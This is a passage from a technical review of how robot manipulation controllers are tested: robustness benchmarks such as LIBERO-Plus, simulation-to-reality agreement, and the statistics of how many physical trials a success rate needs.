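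To test the effect of lighting and camera position, the team repeated each of the 1,434 successful runs three times under altered conditions. With the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, 61.3% of the runs still succeeded. Only 34.0% did with the camera turned by up to 5° about each axis and moved by up to 5 centimetres. Changing the lighting made more than half of the previously successful pick-ups fail, but only about 5% of the previously successful runs that moved one object near another.

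Retesting only the runs that succeeded makes these figures look somewhat worse than they should. It leaves out scenes that failed in normal light but would have succeeded in brighter light. Also, if the model or the simulator is partly random, some runs would have failed when repeated even with no change. But this can't explain why the camera mattered so much more than the lighting, because both tests began with the same 1,434 runs.

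### Seven disturbances and an ignored instruction

By 2025, newer models had nearly perfect scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, one each for spatial relations, objects, goals and long sequences. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps these tasks and adds seven kinds of disturbance, which gives 10,030 variants. The table lists each kind of disturbance with the average drop in score over the ten models in the paper's first experiments.

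| Factor | What changes | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance up to doubled, position moved around the scene by 15° to 75°, or direction turned by 2° to 10° | 62 |
| Starting pose | Random shifts in the arm's initial joint positions | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, jitter and similar image faults | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved or turned | 30 |
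| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Wording | A language model rewrites the instruction | 25 |
| Background | New textures on walls, table or floor | 23 |

The averages conceal some near-total failures. The model π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but only 15.8% with a changed camera and 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Fei and colleagues call the disturbances modest, which seems too generous for a camera placed twice as far away or 75° further round. Changes that large amount to a different installation rather than an accidental bump. *VLATest* had already found large losses with camera changes of 5° and 5 centimetres, though in much weaker models.

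Wrist cameras explain some of the differences. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, also receives images from a camera on the arm's wrist, and it had a 59.7% success rate when the main camera moved. A version without the wrist camera fell to 16.8%. When the team blacked out the main view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The wrist camera moves with the arm and views the object from close by, so moving the main camera or changing the lighting elsewhere in the room affects its images less.

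The team suspected that rewording caused little loss because the models were not using the instruction at all. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success stayed largely unchanged on the object suite and fell significantly only on the long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and in the runs the team examined, the arm tended to carry out the original task. Apparently the image alone was enough for the model to select the task it had been trained on in that scene.

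When a benchmark counts unchanged success as robustness, a controller that ignores words gets a perfect score for robustness to changes in wording. Testers therefore also need disturbances that should change the controller's behaviour, such as the swapped object.

### Scores since the first release

Developers can raise a model's score on *LIBERO-Plus* by training it on disturbed scenes. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 successful runs, which raised one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. The higher score measures how well the model copes with kinds of change it has practised, whereas the score of a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks comes closer to measuring how it would cope with changes that nobody prepared it for.

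Three papers from August to November 2026 report models of the second sort: *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). *RoboSeed* tested a model called ABot-M0. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Trained on the disturbances | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
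| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | No | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 81.0 | 67.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | Yes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| StarVLA-OFT (August 2026) | No | 47.0 | 60.1 | 96.3 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| StellaVLA (August 2026) | No, but receives a demonstration | 70.5 | 74.8 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 85.1 |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | No | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| Leap-VLA (November 2026) | No | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 70.2 | 69.2 |

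Training on disturbed scenes nearly solved the camera problem for OpenVLA-OFT but hardly helped with the starting pose. The 2026 models do far better on starting pose without that training. Camera and starting pose are still the two weakest factors for three of the four models.

To reach 85.1%, StellaVLA retrieved a demonstration of the same task before each run and gave the model a structured account of it, including sub-goals and movements. Success on the undisturbed tasks fell from 98.8% to 62.4% when Xu and colleagues withheld the demonstration, and to 44.9% when they supplied one of the wrong task. An owner would therefore need a suitable demonstration for every job. StarVLA-OFT has the same backbone, action module and training data as StellaVLA but receives no demonstration, so it is fairer to compare with the other rows.

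Leap-VLA's overall score is no higher than that of the best model in the 2025 paper (69.6%), but its strengths and weaknesses are reversed. It does well when camera position and starting pose change, but poorly on lighting and background (55.6%), which affected the better 2025 models least. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on geometry and motion but is overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss these differences between the models.

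*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) quotes high scores for two other models, 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, that are harder to classify. According to the paper, VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept the one that did best on *LIBERO-Plus*. A benchmark used to choose a design is no longer an independent test of it, even if the model never trained on a disturbed scene. In the Higham team's own runs, π0.5 averaged about 86% and VLANeXt about 77% across all suites and disturbances. Those runs used versions trained on all four suites together, which may not be the versions behind the published scores.

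### Faults elsewhere in the loop

*LIBERO-Plus* alters the scene, the instruction and the images, but in a working robot the joint sensors can also drift and commands can arrive late. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore disturbs five parts of the closed loop: vision, language, the robot's sense of its own position, the execution of actions, and the environment. It applies 22 disturbances at three strengths to each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, with five random seeds per combination. That makes 13,200 disturbed runs per model, and 93,800 runs across seven models when the undisturbed runs are included.

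Disturbances reduced success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. Undisturbed scores did not reliably predict disturbed ones. CogACT and AVA-VLA had similar success rates without disturbances (94% and 95%), but fell to 58.3% and 49.7% with them.

Hiding part of the camera image reduced success the most, with models retaining an average of 32.7% of their undisturbed success. They retained 39.1% when the reported gripper position contained errors and 47.7% when commands were delayed. Other disturbances severely affected some models but barely affected others. OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% of its success under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three strengths. The two models would have looked similar if the designers had tested only mild blur.

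The wording of an instruction does affect OpenVLA-OFT, although an empty instruction made little difference on one suite. When Chen's team added competing content to the instruction, the model retained 0.4% of its success, compared with 64% to 67% for the other changes of wording. The model may depend on the instruction looking familiar without making much use of its meaning.

### From a benchmark score to a workplace

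These benchmarks show which named factors a controller is sensitive to, within the tested range, and they allow controllers to be compared under equal conditions, including the same test software. UniVLA, for example, completed 95.2% of the undisturbed tasks in Fei's tests but 79.0% in Chen's, where every run stops after 220 steps. Both benchmarks run entirely in simulation, so they don't test whether the results transfer to hardware.

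The overall score is a weighted average, and its weights come from the designers' list of disturbances. Ten of the 22 disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* concern vision and two concern the environment. *LIBERO-Plus* has 1,601 variants with sensor noise and 1,076 with a new background. These proportions have nothing to do with how often a robot meets each condition at work. If condition i holds in a share wᵢ of the robot's runs, and it succeeds at rate sᵢ under that condition, its expected success rate is

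P = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

ABot-M0 and Leap-VLA each complete between 96% and 97% of the undisturbed tasks. If a fifth of the runs in a workplace were disturbed as severely as in the benchmark, and always by lighting, ABot-M0 would succeed in 96.4% of all runs and Leap-VLA in 87.7%. If the disturbance were always to the camera, Leap-VLA would do better, succeeding in 92.5% of all runs compared with 90.5% for ABot-M0. The benchmark supplies only the values of s, so the values of w have to come from observing the workplace.

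The assumption about severity is a large one, because Leap-VLA succeeded in 80.4% of the easiest variants and 53.3% of the hardest. The difficulty levels also don't correspond to physical amounts of disturbance, since Fei and colleagues assigned them based on how well four models of the time performed.

Real disturbances also arrive together. Let s₀ be the success rate without disturbance, sₐ and s_b the rates with one disturbance each, and s_ab the rate with both. If each disturbance removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, then

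s_ab = sₐ s_b / s₀

OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% undisturbed, 59.7% with a changed camera and 76.7% with sensor noise, so this rule predicts 47% with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs drawn from six types of disturbance, with 2,000 trials per condition. Their measure of interaction, a covariance among the successful runs, simplifies to

Δ = (s₀ s_ab − sₐ s_b) / (s₀ + sₐ + s_b + s_ab)²

which is zero when the rule holds and negative when the pair does more damage than the rule predicts. It was consistently negative. Multiplying single-factor scores together therefore gives too optimistic an estimate for a room where the light, the camera and the objects have all changed. The 10,030 variants of the main benchmark each belong to a single kind of disturbance.

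### Successful runs that nobody would accept

All the scores so far come from oracles that check only the result. *MANGO* describes runs that the oracle passed even though the robot dropped an object beside a cabinet door, then accidentally pushed it inside while closing the door.

Higham and colleagues measured how the robot moved in the successful runs on *LIBERO-Plus*. They recorded the duration, the total movement of the gripper, the distance covered by the hand and the joints, and the jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high values wear out the arm. With the hand's position x recorded every Δt seconds, the jerk at step t is

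‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / (Δt)³

and the team averaged it over each run. For each task they compared the disturbed runs with the undisturbed ones, then took the median change over the ten tasks of a suite. These are the results for the spatial suite with a changed camera.

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
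| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The two models are almost equally robust by success rate, but π0.5 became slower and rougher and opened and closed its gripper much more. In one successful run, it dropped the bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate.

Success rates give some information about the motion. Across 63 combinations of model, suite and disturbance, larger drops in success rate were associated with larger changes in duration, jerk and gripper movement, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.56. These correlations are too weak to use success rates in place of motion measurements, or the reverse.

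Analyzing only successful runs introduces a bias. On the goal suite, gripper movement varied 28% less between π0.5's successful runs under changed lighting than under normal lighting. Higham and colleagues suggest that the robot may fail after bad grasps it would have recovered from in normal light, leaving only the clean runs in the sample. If so, movement could look steadier even though the controller is performing worse.

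Jerk is also a poor proxy for harm, because an arm can push a glass off the table while moving smoothly, or move jerkily without touching anything it shouldn't. The safety rules in *SafeVLA-Bench* address harm more directly, but someone has to write such rules and choose their limits.

### Comparing runs with each other

Metamorphic testing reduces the need for a separate rule for every task. The tester specifies how the results of two related runs should compare, without having to state the right answer for either. In the textbook example, a program that computes sines should give the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the values clearly differ, the program has a fault. Software engineers already test data-analytics software and graphics drivers this way, and Valle and colleagues apply the method to robots controlled by VLAs.

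Suppose a robot arm picks up an apple, and the tester then repeats the run with one change. If the change is an extra mug at the far edge of the table, the arm should follow nearly the same path. If it is an apple 5 centimetres further left, the arm should close its gripper about 5 centimetres further left. For the mug, the tester could compare the hand's positions x(t) and y(t) in the two runs through their greatest separation,

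D = max over t of ‖x(t) − y(t)‖

and report a violation when D exceeds, say, 3 centimetres. Nobody has to define the correct path, and the same relation applies to a sponge or a bottle.

Fei's swapped instruction can serve as the opposite kind of relation, one that requires the motion to change. If the instruction names the tomato sauce instead of the soup and the robot follows nearly the same path, it violates the relation.

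A violation of the relation shows that two runs are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Both may be acceptable, since there can be two good ways around a mug. A controller can also satisfy the relation and still fail, for example by knocking over the same glass in both runs. Some VLAs generate their actions from random noise, so they never move in exactly the same way twice. The tester should therefore repeat identical runs first, measure how much they differ, and set the threshold for a violation above that.

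### Generating an oracle from the instruction

Software can also write the detailed oracle. *MANGO* splits an instruction such as "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into four steps: open the fridge, pick up the bottle, place it in the fridge, and close the fridge. It builds a check for each step from functions that the simulator already provides, such as one that tests whether the door is open. A run passes only if every step passes. If two objects are independent of each other, the oracle allows the robot to handle them in either order.

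Language models first write a library of reusable steps, then a check for each step, and finally the ordered list of steps for each instruction. At each stage, one agent proposes a version, another assesses it, and a judge decides whether it needs revision. Over ten attempts per task, 79.0% of the oracles for ten long LIBERO tasks ran in the simulator, as did 93.3% of those for 24 tasks with a simulated humanoid. With only openly available models, the shares were 51.3% and 44.6%. An oracle may fail to run because, for example, the language model has called a simulator function that doesn't exist.

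On 2,814 robot runs, the generated oracles detected about as many failures as the benchmarks' own oracles and accurately identified the step that had gone wrong, which is useful for debugging. But the evaluation treated the benchmarks' oracles as correct. If a generated oracle rejected a run that the original had passed, the rejection counted as a false alarm, even if the robot had dropped the bottle on the way. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the generated oracles are better at catching bad successes. Checks of this kind also miss some bad behaviour. The check for picking up the bottle tests only whether the robot is holding it, so a crushed bottle would pass.

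## How far simulation results hold on physical robots

Nearly all the failure searches and benchmark scores described so far come from simulation, and a simulator can be accurate in some respects but not others. A developer choosing between controllers needs it to rank them correctly. A buyer who wants to know how often the robot will fail needs accurate success rates, which is a stricter requirement. A tester looking for faults needs the simulated and physical robots to fail in the same situations. Studies that ran the same controllers in both settings reached quite different conclusions about ranking, success rates and failures.

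### Where simulators depart from reality

A simulator computes motion in small time steps from a simplified model, and the simplifications matter most when objects touch. The simulator usually replaces an object's surface with a few simpler shapes to compute collisions quickly. A fast object can also pass through another in a single step without the simulator detecting contact.

Friction and mass affect every grasp, but developers seldom measure them for the objects in a scene. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated copy of a tabletop scene from one video. The system uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction from its appearance alone.

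Delay matters because the controller acts on an image that is already out of date. If an arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and the image is a thirtieth of a second old, the hand is a centimetre from where the image shows it. The simulator in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), by X Square Robot, delivers camera images one step late so that it can run faster. The delays on a physical robot may be longer or shorter.

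Motors also respond differently in simulation than on a physical robot. The X Square team replayed recorded arm movements in simulation and searched for the controller's stiffness and damping gains that best reproduced the real hand's path. This brought the simulated arm to within millimetres of the real one. But the team warns that these gains may not be the best for handling objects, where impacts and unmeasured forces also affect the motion.

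For controllers that use cameras, rendering and sensor noise can matter as much as physics. Simulated lighting and textures differ from real ones, so a network trained on real images receives unfamiliar input in simulation. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) adjusted the simulated lights until their controller performed as well as possible. They also used the same random seeds in simulation and on the physical robot to remove differences caused by the controller's randomness.

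### Ranking controllers

The highest agreement on ranking comes from a simulator with no physics engine. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on recordings of real robot arms. The model receives the recent camera images and the controller's next action, and generates the images that should follow. The controller responds to those images, and the loop continues for 30 seconds. Errors can compound because the model continues from its own flawed images. To address this, the team trained it partly on its own imperfect predictions.

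Researchers used simulation to test eight controllers already ranked on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on physical trials. Each simulated run began with the first images of a real trial, and GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored the run's progress from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 runs, the controllers' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and 1 means they lie exactly on a rising one. The comparison took 100 GPU-hours.

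The correlation was lower, at 0.901, when the team counted only full successes. Generated objects often break up or change shape once the robot touches them, and the 0-to-5 scale gives partial credit to runs spoiled this way. GPT-4o also scored more leniently than people did, by roughly one point on average across about 100 runs, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Leniency that raises every controller's score equally doesn't affect the correlation, so the result supports using the system to choose between controllers, but not to estimate how often one will succeed.

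Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as mines, disaster sites and spacecraft. The resulting scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, which they used because no robot had done the tasks in those places. The new backgrounds therefore hardly changed the ranking, but this test can't show whether that ranking would be correct in a real mine.

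Ranawaka's team used a measure called mean maximum rank violation, which counts only ranking errors. For each controller, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that controller and any other that simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all controllers. On a fruit-serving task, for example, two controllers succeeded in 4% and 8% of real runs but 20% and 12% of simulated ones. Simulation reversed their order, but their real success rates differed by only 4 percentage points, so the measure for the five controllers on that task was 0.016. The average over seven tasks was 0.018.

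These good results are for controllers trained on real data. The team also trained two versions of the VLA π0.5 to put a marker in a drawer, one on simulated demonstrations and one on real ones. The version trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 20% of real runs, while the version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and 60% of real runs. A developer who relied on simulation would have chosen the controller that did worse on the real robot. Each version did better in the setting it was trained in, so a simulated ranking is hard to trust when only some of the controllers were trained on simulated data.

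A good correlation in one simulator is also weak evidence of a good correlation in another. Ranawaka's team ran the same controllers on the same tasks in an older system, PolaRiS, and found correlations ranging from −0.40 to 0.82. The team built the PolaRiS scenes itself and skipped the brief training on simulated data that PolaRiS relies on, so the system's developers might have obtained better results.

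### Correlation and absolute error

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates can be close to 1 even when every simulated rate is badly wrong, because halving all the simulated rates, or lowering them all by 20 points, leaves it unchanged. The table compares the correlations in the *SimFoundry* experiments with the average gap between the real and simulated success rates, calculated from the paired rates.

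| Task | Controllers | Correlation | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 3 | 0.883 | 47 |
| Put marker in drawer | 3 | 0.915 | 39 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.910 | 21 |
| Serve fruit | 5 | 0.960 | 8 |
| Put cup in bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 15 |
| Put marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 2 |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.810 | 10 |

In the dish-stacking task, the three controllers succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real runs, but only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. Table clearing has the lowest correlation, but its simulated success rates are much closer to the real ones.

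A correlation over three controllers is also weak evidence. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.883 about 16% of the time. With eight controllers, a correlation that high is much less likely to arise by chance, but a wide spread of ability still raises it. If some controllers hardly ever succeed and others nearly always do, even a crude simulator will put them roughly in order.

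The three tasks with the largest gaps have several steps, and the differences between simulation and reality compound with each step. If a robot completes each of four steps 95% of the time in reality and 75% in simulation, it completes the whole task 81% of the time in reality and 32% in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues tried starting the simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. For the drawer task, this raised the simulated rates from 4%, 20% and 0% to 52%, 76% and 36%, close to the real rates of 48%, 60% and 32%. However, the real robot still had to open the drawer, so the rates are for different tasks and their similarity doesn't show that the simulator had become accurate.

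The *X2Real Technical Report*, from X Square, compares one controller across eight tasks rather than several controllers on the same task. The team trained the controller further on real demonstrations only, then tested it on a physical robot and in a simulated copy of the same booth. Real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.74 across all eight tasks and 0.96 across the five easier ones. The report gives most prominence to a correlation of 0.84, which is for a score that credits partial progress. All three correlations measure how well simulation separates easy tasks from hard ones for this controller, but a simulator could do that well and still rank two controllers wrongly.

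One of the harder tasks was to put a pair of glasses on a shelf using both arms. The controller succeeded in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. In simulation it often needed several attempts. A failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the controller had not learned to handle folded glasses. Repeated attempts did less harm when it had to put a spoon in a bowl. Its success rates on that task were fairly close, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, even though it picked up the spoon on the first try in reality and needed about ten tries in simulation.

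Simulation can also greatly overestimate real performance. Ranawaka's team trained a controller for a two-armed robot entirely on simulated demonstrations of throwing away trash. It succeeded in 97% of simulated runs and in none of the real ones. Training on nine additional variants of the objects raised the real success rate to 28% but left the simulated rate at 97%. Since the same simulated rate corresponded to two different real rates, no fixed correction could convert one into the other.

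### Whether the same failures occur

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) examined whether individual failures carry over from simulation to the physical robot. They used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. Its neural network turns each camera image into a forward speed and a turning speed.

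The team searched for disturbances made of up to ten circular patches of random noise, each 3 to 10 pixels in radius, that together covered less than 10% of the image. They aimed to change the turning speed as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. They averaged the change over 51 images chosen to represent the situations in a set of 16,048, because a disturbance fitted to one image might have no effect on the next. They also biased the search towards the parts of the image that most influenced the network's output.

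This search used only recorded images, so the team then tested all 600 resulting disturbances in a driving simulator, twice each because results vary between runs. In the median search, 70% of the disturbances made the simulated rover leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search.

For the physical tests, the team selected 30 disturbances that had caused a simulated failure, ranging from the quickest to the slowest, and 30 that had not, ranging from the fewest altered pixels to the most. The real rover drove once with each. After every recharge, it first had to complete two undisturbed laps, which reduced the risk of attributing a battery problem to a disturbance. The team compared each of the 60 physical runs with both simulated runs, making 120 comparisons.

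| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The real rover also failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated rover failed, a precision of 0.95. Simulation had shown 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 0.67. The real rover left the track in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulated run was clean. Disturbances that caused simulated failures were therefore well worth trying on the robot, but a clean simulated run gave almost no reason to skip the physical test.

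The 28 misses are simulated runs, and since each disturbance counts twice, they come from between 14 and 28 different disturbances. The recall also depends on the team having selected equal numbers of simulated failures and clean runs. If 70% of all disturbances caused simulated failures, and the selected ones were typical of their groups, recall over the full set would be about 0.82, and the 47% figure would stay the same.

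The simulator may not have caused all the misses. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends, which left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the disturbances would work on more than one track, so the study can't separate the effect of the track from that of the simulator. The pass criteria also differed. The rover failed in simulation when its centre was too far from the middle of the road, but on the real track it failed when both front wheels had crossed the tape and the camera could no longer see it.

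The simulator gave some indication of severity. Among disturbances that caused failures both in simulation and on the real rover, those that acted quickly in simulation also tended to act quickly on the rover, with a correlation of 0.617. But the study covers only one network, one robot and one kind of disturbance. Other kinds may behave differently, as Stocco's team found with degraded and adversarial images.

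### Correcting simulation with a few real runs

If developers measure a simulator's error, they can still use it to estimate real performance. SureSim, the method that Badithela's team developed, starts with a random sample of situations, such as different objects for an arm to pick up. The controller attempts all of them in simulation and a random subset of n on the physical robot. Let fᵢ be the simulated score in situation i, Yᵢ the real score, and N the number of situations tested only in simulation. The estimate of average real performance is

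μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where the first sum covers all the situations and the second covers only the pairs. Suppose the simulated scores average 0.50, and the real scores are on average 0.12 higher than their simulated partners. The estimate is then 0.62. If the simulator were exactly 0.12 too low every time, the correction would remove its error completely.

A statistical procedure then computes an interval around the estimate that contains the true average with a chosen probability (90% in these experiments). This probability holds however inaccurate the simulator is, but a poor simulator makes the interval wider.

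The team first took a controller that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on picking up many other objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated runs and 700 extra simulated objects, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72. The interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real runs alone. Without simulation, the team would have needed over a quarter more physical trials to get an interval that narrow, so the reduction was useful but modest.

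Whether there is any saving depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from one situation to the next. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation, the variance of the difference is

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

With unlimited simulation, the only uncertainty left comes from the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores. SureSim can therefore help only if this variance is smaller than σ_Y², the variance of the real scores, which requires the correlation ρ to be greater than σ_f / (2σ_Y). When the two standard deviations are equal, ρ has to exceed 0.5. In that case, the difference has 56% of the variance of the real scores at a correlation of 0.72, but 210% at −0.05, where the correction adds more noise than the simulated runs remove.

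Both cases occurred with a version of π0 that the team had trained to put objects in a box. When objects started from any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59, and SureSim saved about 20% of the physical trials. When the team left out the fourth position but kept the same controller and simulator, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. Most of the correlation had come from the fourth position being harder than the others both in simulation and on the physical robot. Among the three easier positions, the simulated scores did not help predict which objects would cause trouble.

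These correlations are across situations for a single controller, while *RoboWorld*'s 0.989 is across controllers, so a developer can't use that figure to predict how much SureSim will save. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated situations come from the same population as the paired ones. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. They had about 120 real objects with 3D models and took the extra objects from a library of digital models, leaving out any that were unlike all the real ones.

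Adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a point. In the four-position test, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after about 500 extra runs. Even with 50,000, which the team reached by reusing objects, its width stayed above the minimum set by the differences between the 60 real scores and their paired simulated scores.

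## Physical trials and what a success rate can prove

Physical trials include the real friction, delays and lighting that a simulator only approximates, but robot teams run few of them because someone has to set up, watch and tidy up after each one. SureSim showed that adding simulated runs can reduce the uncertainty, though only to a limited extent. If the tester chose and counted the physical trials properly, arithmetic mostly determines how much a given number of them can establish.

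### The bound after a clean set of trials

The calculation treats each trial as a random draw from stated operating conditions. To test an arm that will clear tables in a canteen, the tester would pick tables, dishes and times of day at random from those the arm will meet there. Let p be the probability that the controller fails in a trial chosen this way. If the trials are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

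(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The 95% means that if testers used this method on many controllers, the bound would be below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

After 20 successes in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, so the controller might still fail about one time in seven. This puts the lowest plausible success rate at 86.1%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give 83.2% for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

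Showing with 95% confidence that a controller succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 straight successes, because a controller with a 90% success rate would pass 28 straight trials 5.2% of the time and 29 straight trials 4.7% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 46 trials. A controller that truly succeeds 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure, so a developer will probably need a controller with a success rate well above 90% to pass.

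To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 trials without a failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a review of 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands, cites an automated test station that completed about 850 trials in 24 hours. At that pace the test would take about five weeks, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,400 trials. Some safety-critical systems need much lower failure rates, which soon become impractical to show by testing alone.

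When k of the n trials fail, the exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. Many robotics papers use the Wilson interval instead, an approximation that behaves sensibly near 0% and 100%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints the 95% Wilson interval for every possible result out of ten. Ten successes give 72% to 100%, nine give 60% to 98%, and five give 24% to 76%.

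### Comparing two controllers

Comparing controllers takes more trials than most people expect, since both success rates are uncertain. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of trials per controller is about

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. For success rates of 60% and 70%, n is 356, the figure Gao and colleagues quote. With 20 trials per controller, even a 20-point gap, such as 12 successes against 16, could easily be due to chance.

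Pairing reduces the number of trials needed to compare two controllers. The tester sets up each scene twice, once for each controller, and looks only at the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate if the two outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. Papers on robot hands don't report this percentage.

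A fixed sample size also wastes trials when one controller is clearly better. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test called N-SCORE that stops once the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running total X, which starts at 1. In each round both controllers attempt the task, the new one scores r₁ and the old one r₀, both between 0 and 1, and the test updates

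X ← X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

where ξ, also between 0 and 1, controls how much one round counts. The algorithm can adjust ξ using earlier results but has to fix it before the next round. When X reaches 20, the test stops and declares the new controller better.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. A round that only the new controller wins multiplies X by 1.5, a round that only the old one wins halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins in a row for the new controller bring X to 25.6 and end the test. If the new controller is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the results after every round without exceeding the 5% error rate.

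Snyder and colleagues applied this to trials from an earlier study, which had run two controllers 50 times each on five physical tasks, for 500 trials in all. A sequential test using only success and failure would have needed 376 trials. N-SCORE needed 286 with graded scores, which give credit for each completed part of a task. Graded scores also settled the comparison on two tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, that the pass-or-fail tests left undecided after all 50 trials per controller. An older sequential method needed only 260 trials with the same graded scores, so on this data the reduction in trials came from grading and early stopping rather than from the new algorithm.

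Graded scores, however, measure how much of the job a controller completes on average rather than how often it finishes. A controller that always completes 80% of the job scores higher than one that finishes the whole job 70% of the time and freezes at the start otherwise. If a partly packed box is useless to the buyer, the second controller is better.

### Trial counts in published papers

Most published experiments include far fewer trials than these calculations require. Of the 113 papers that Abuelsamen reviewed, 89 report an experiment on a physical robot, and 19 of those do not report how many trials they ran. Thirty-nine papers give the number of trials behind each reported success rate. The most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Disclosure has improved somewhat since 2025, but trial counts have not grown.

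Some papers acknowledge the problem. *NoTVLA* (2025) used 20 physical trials per task and method, omitted confidence intervals to keep its tables compact, and described the physical results as sanity checks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) warns that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50% and ±19 points when it is near 90%, and advises at least 100 runs per task. A team at Toyota Research Institute, quoted by Abuelsamen, sees a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise".

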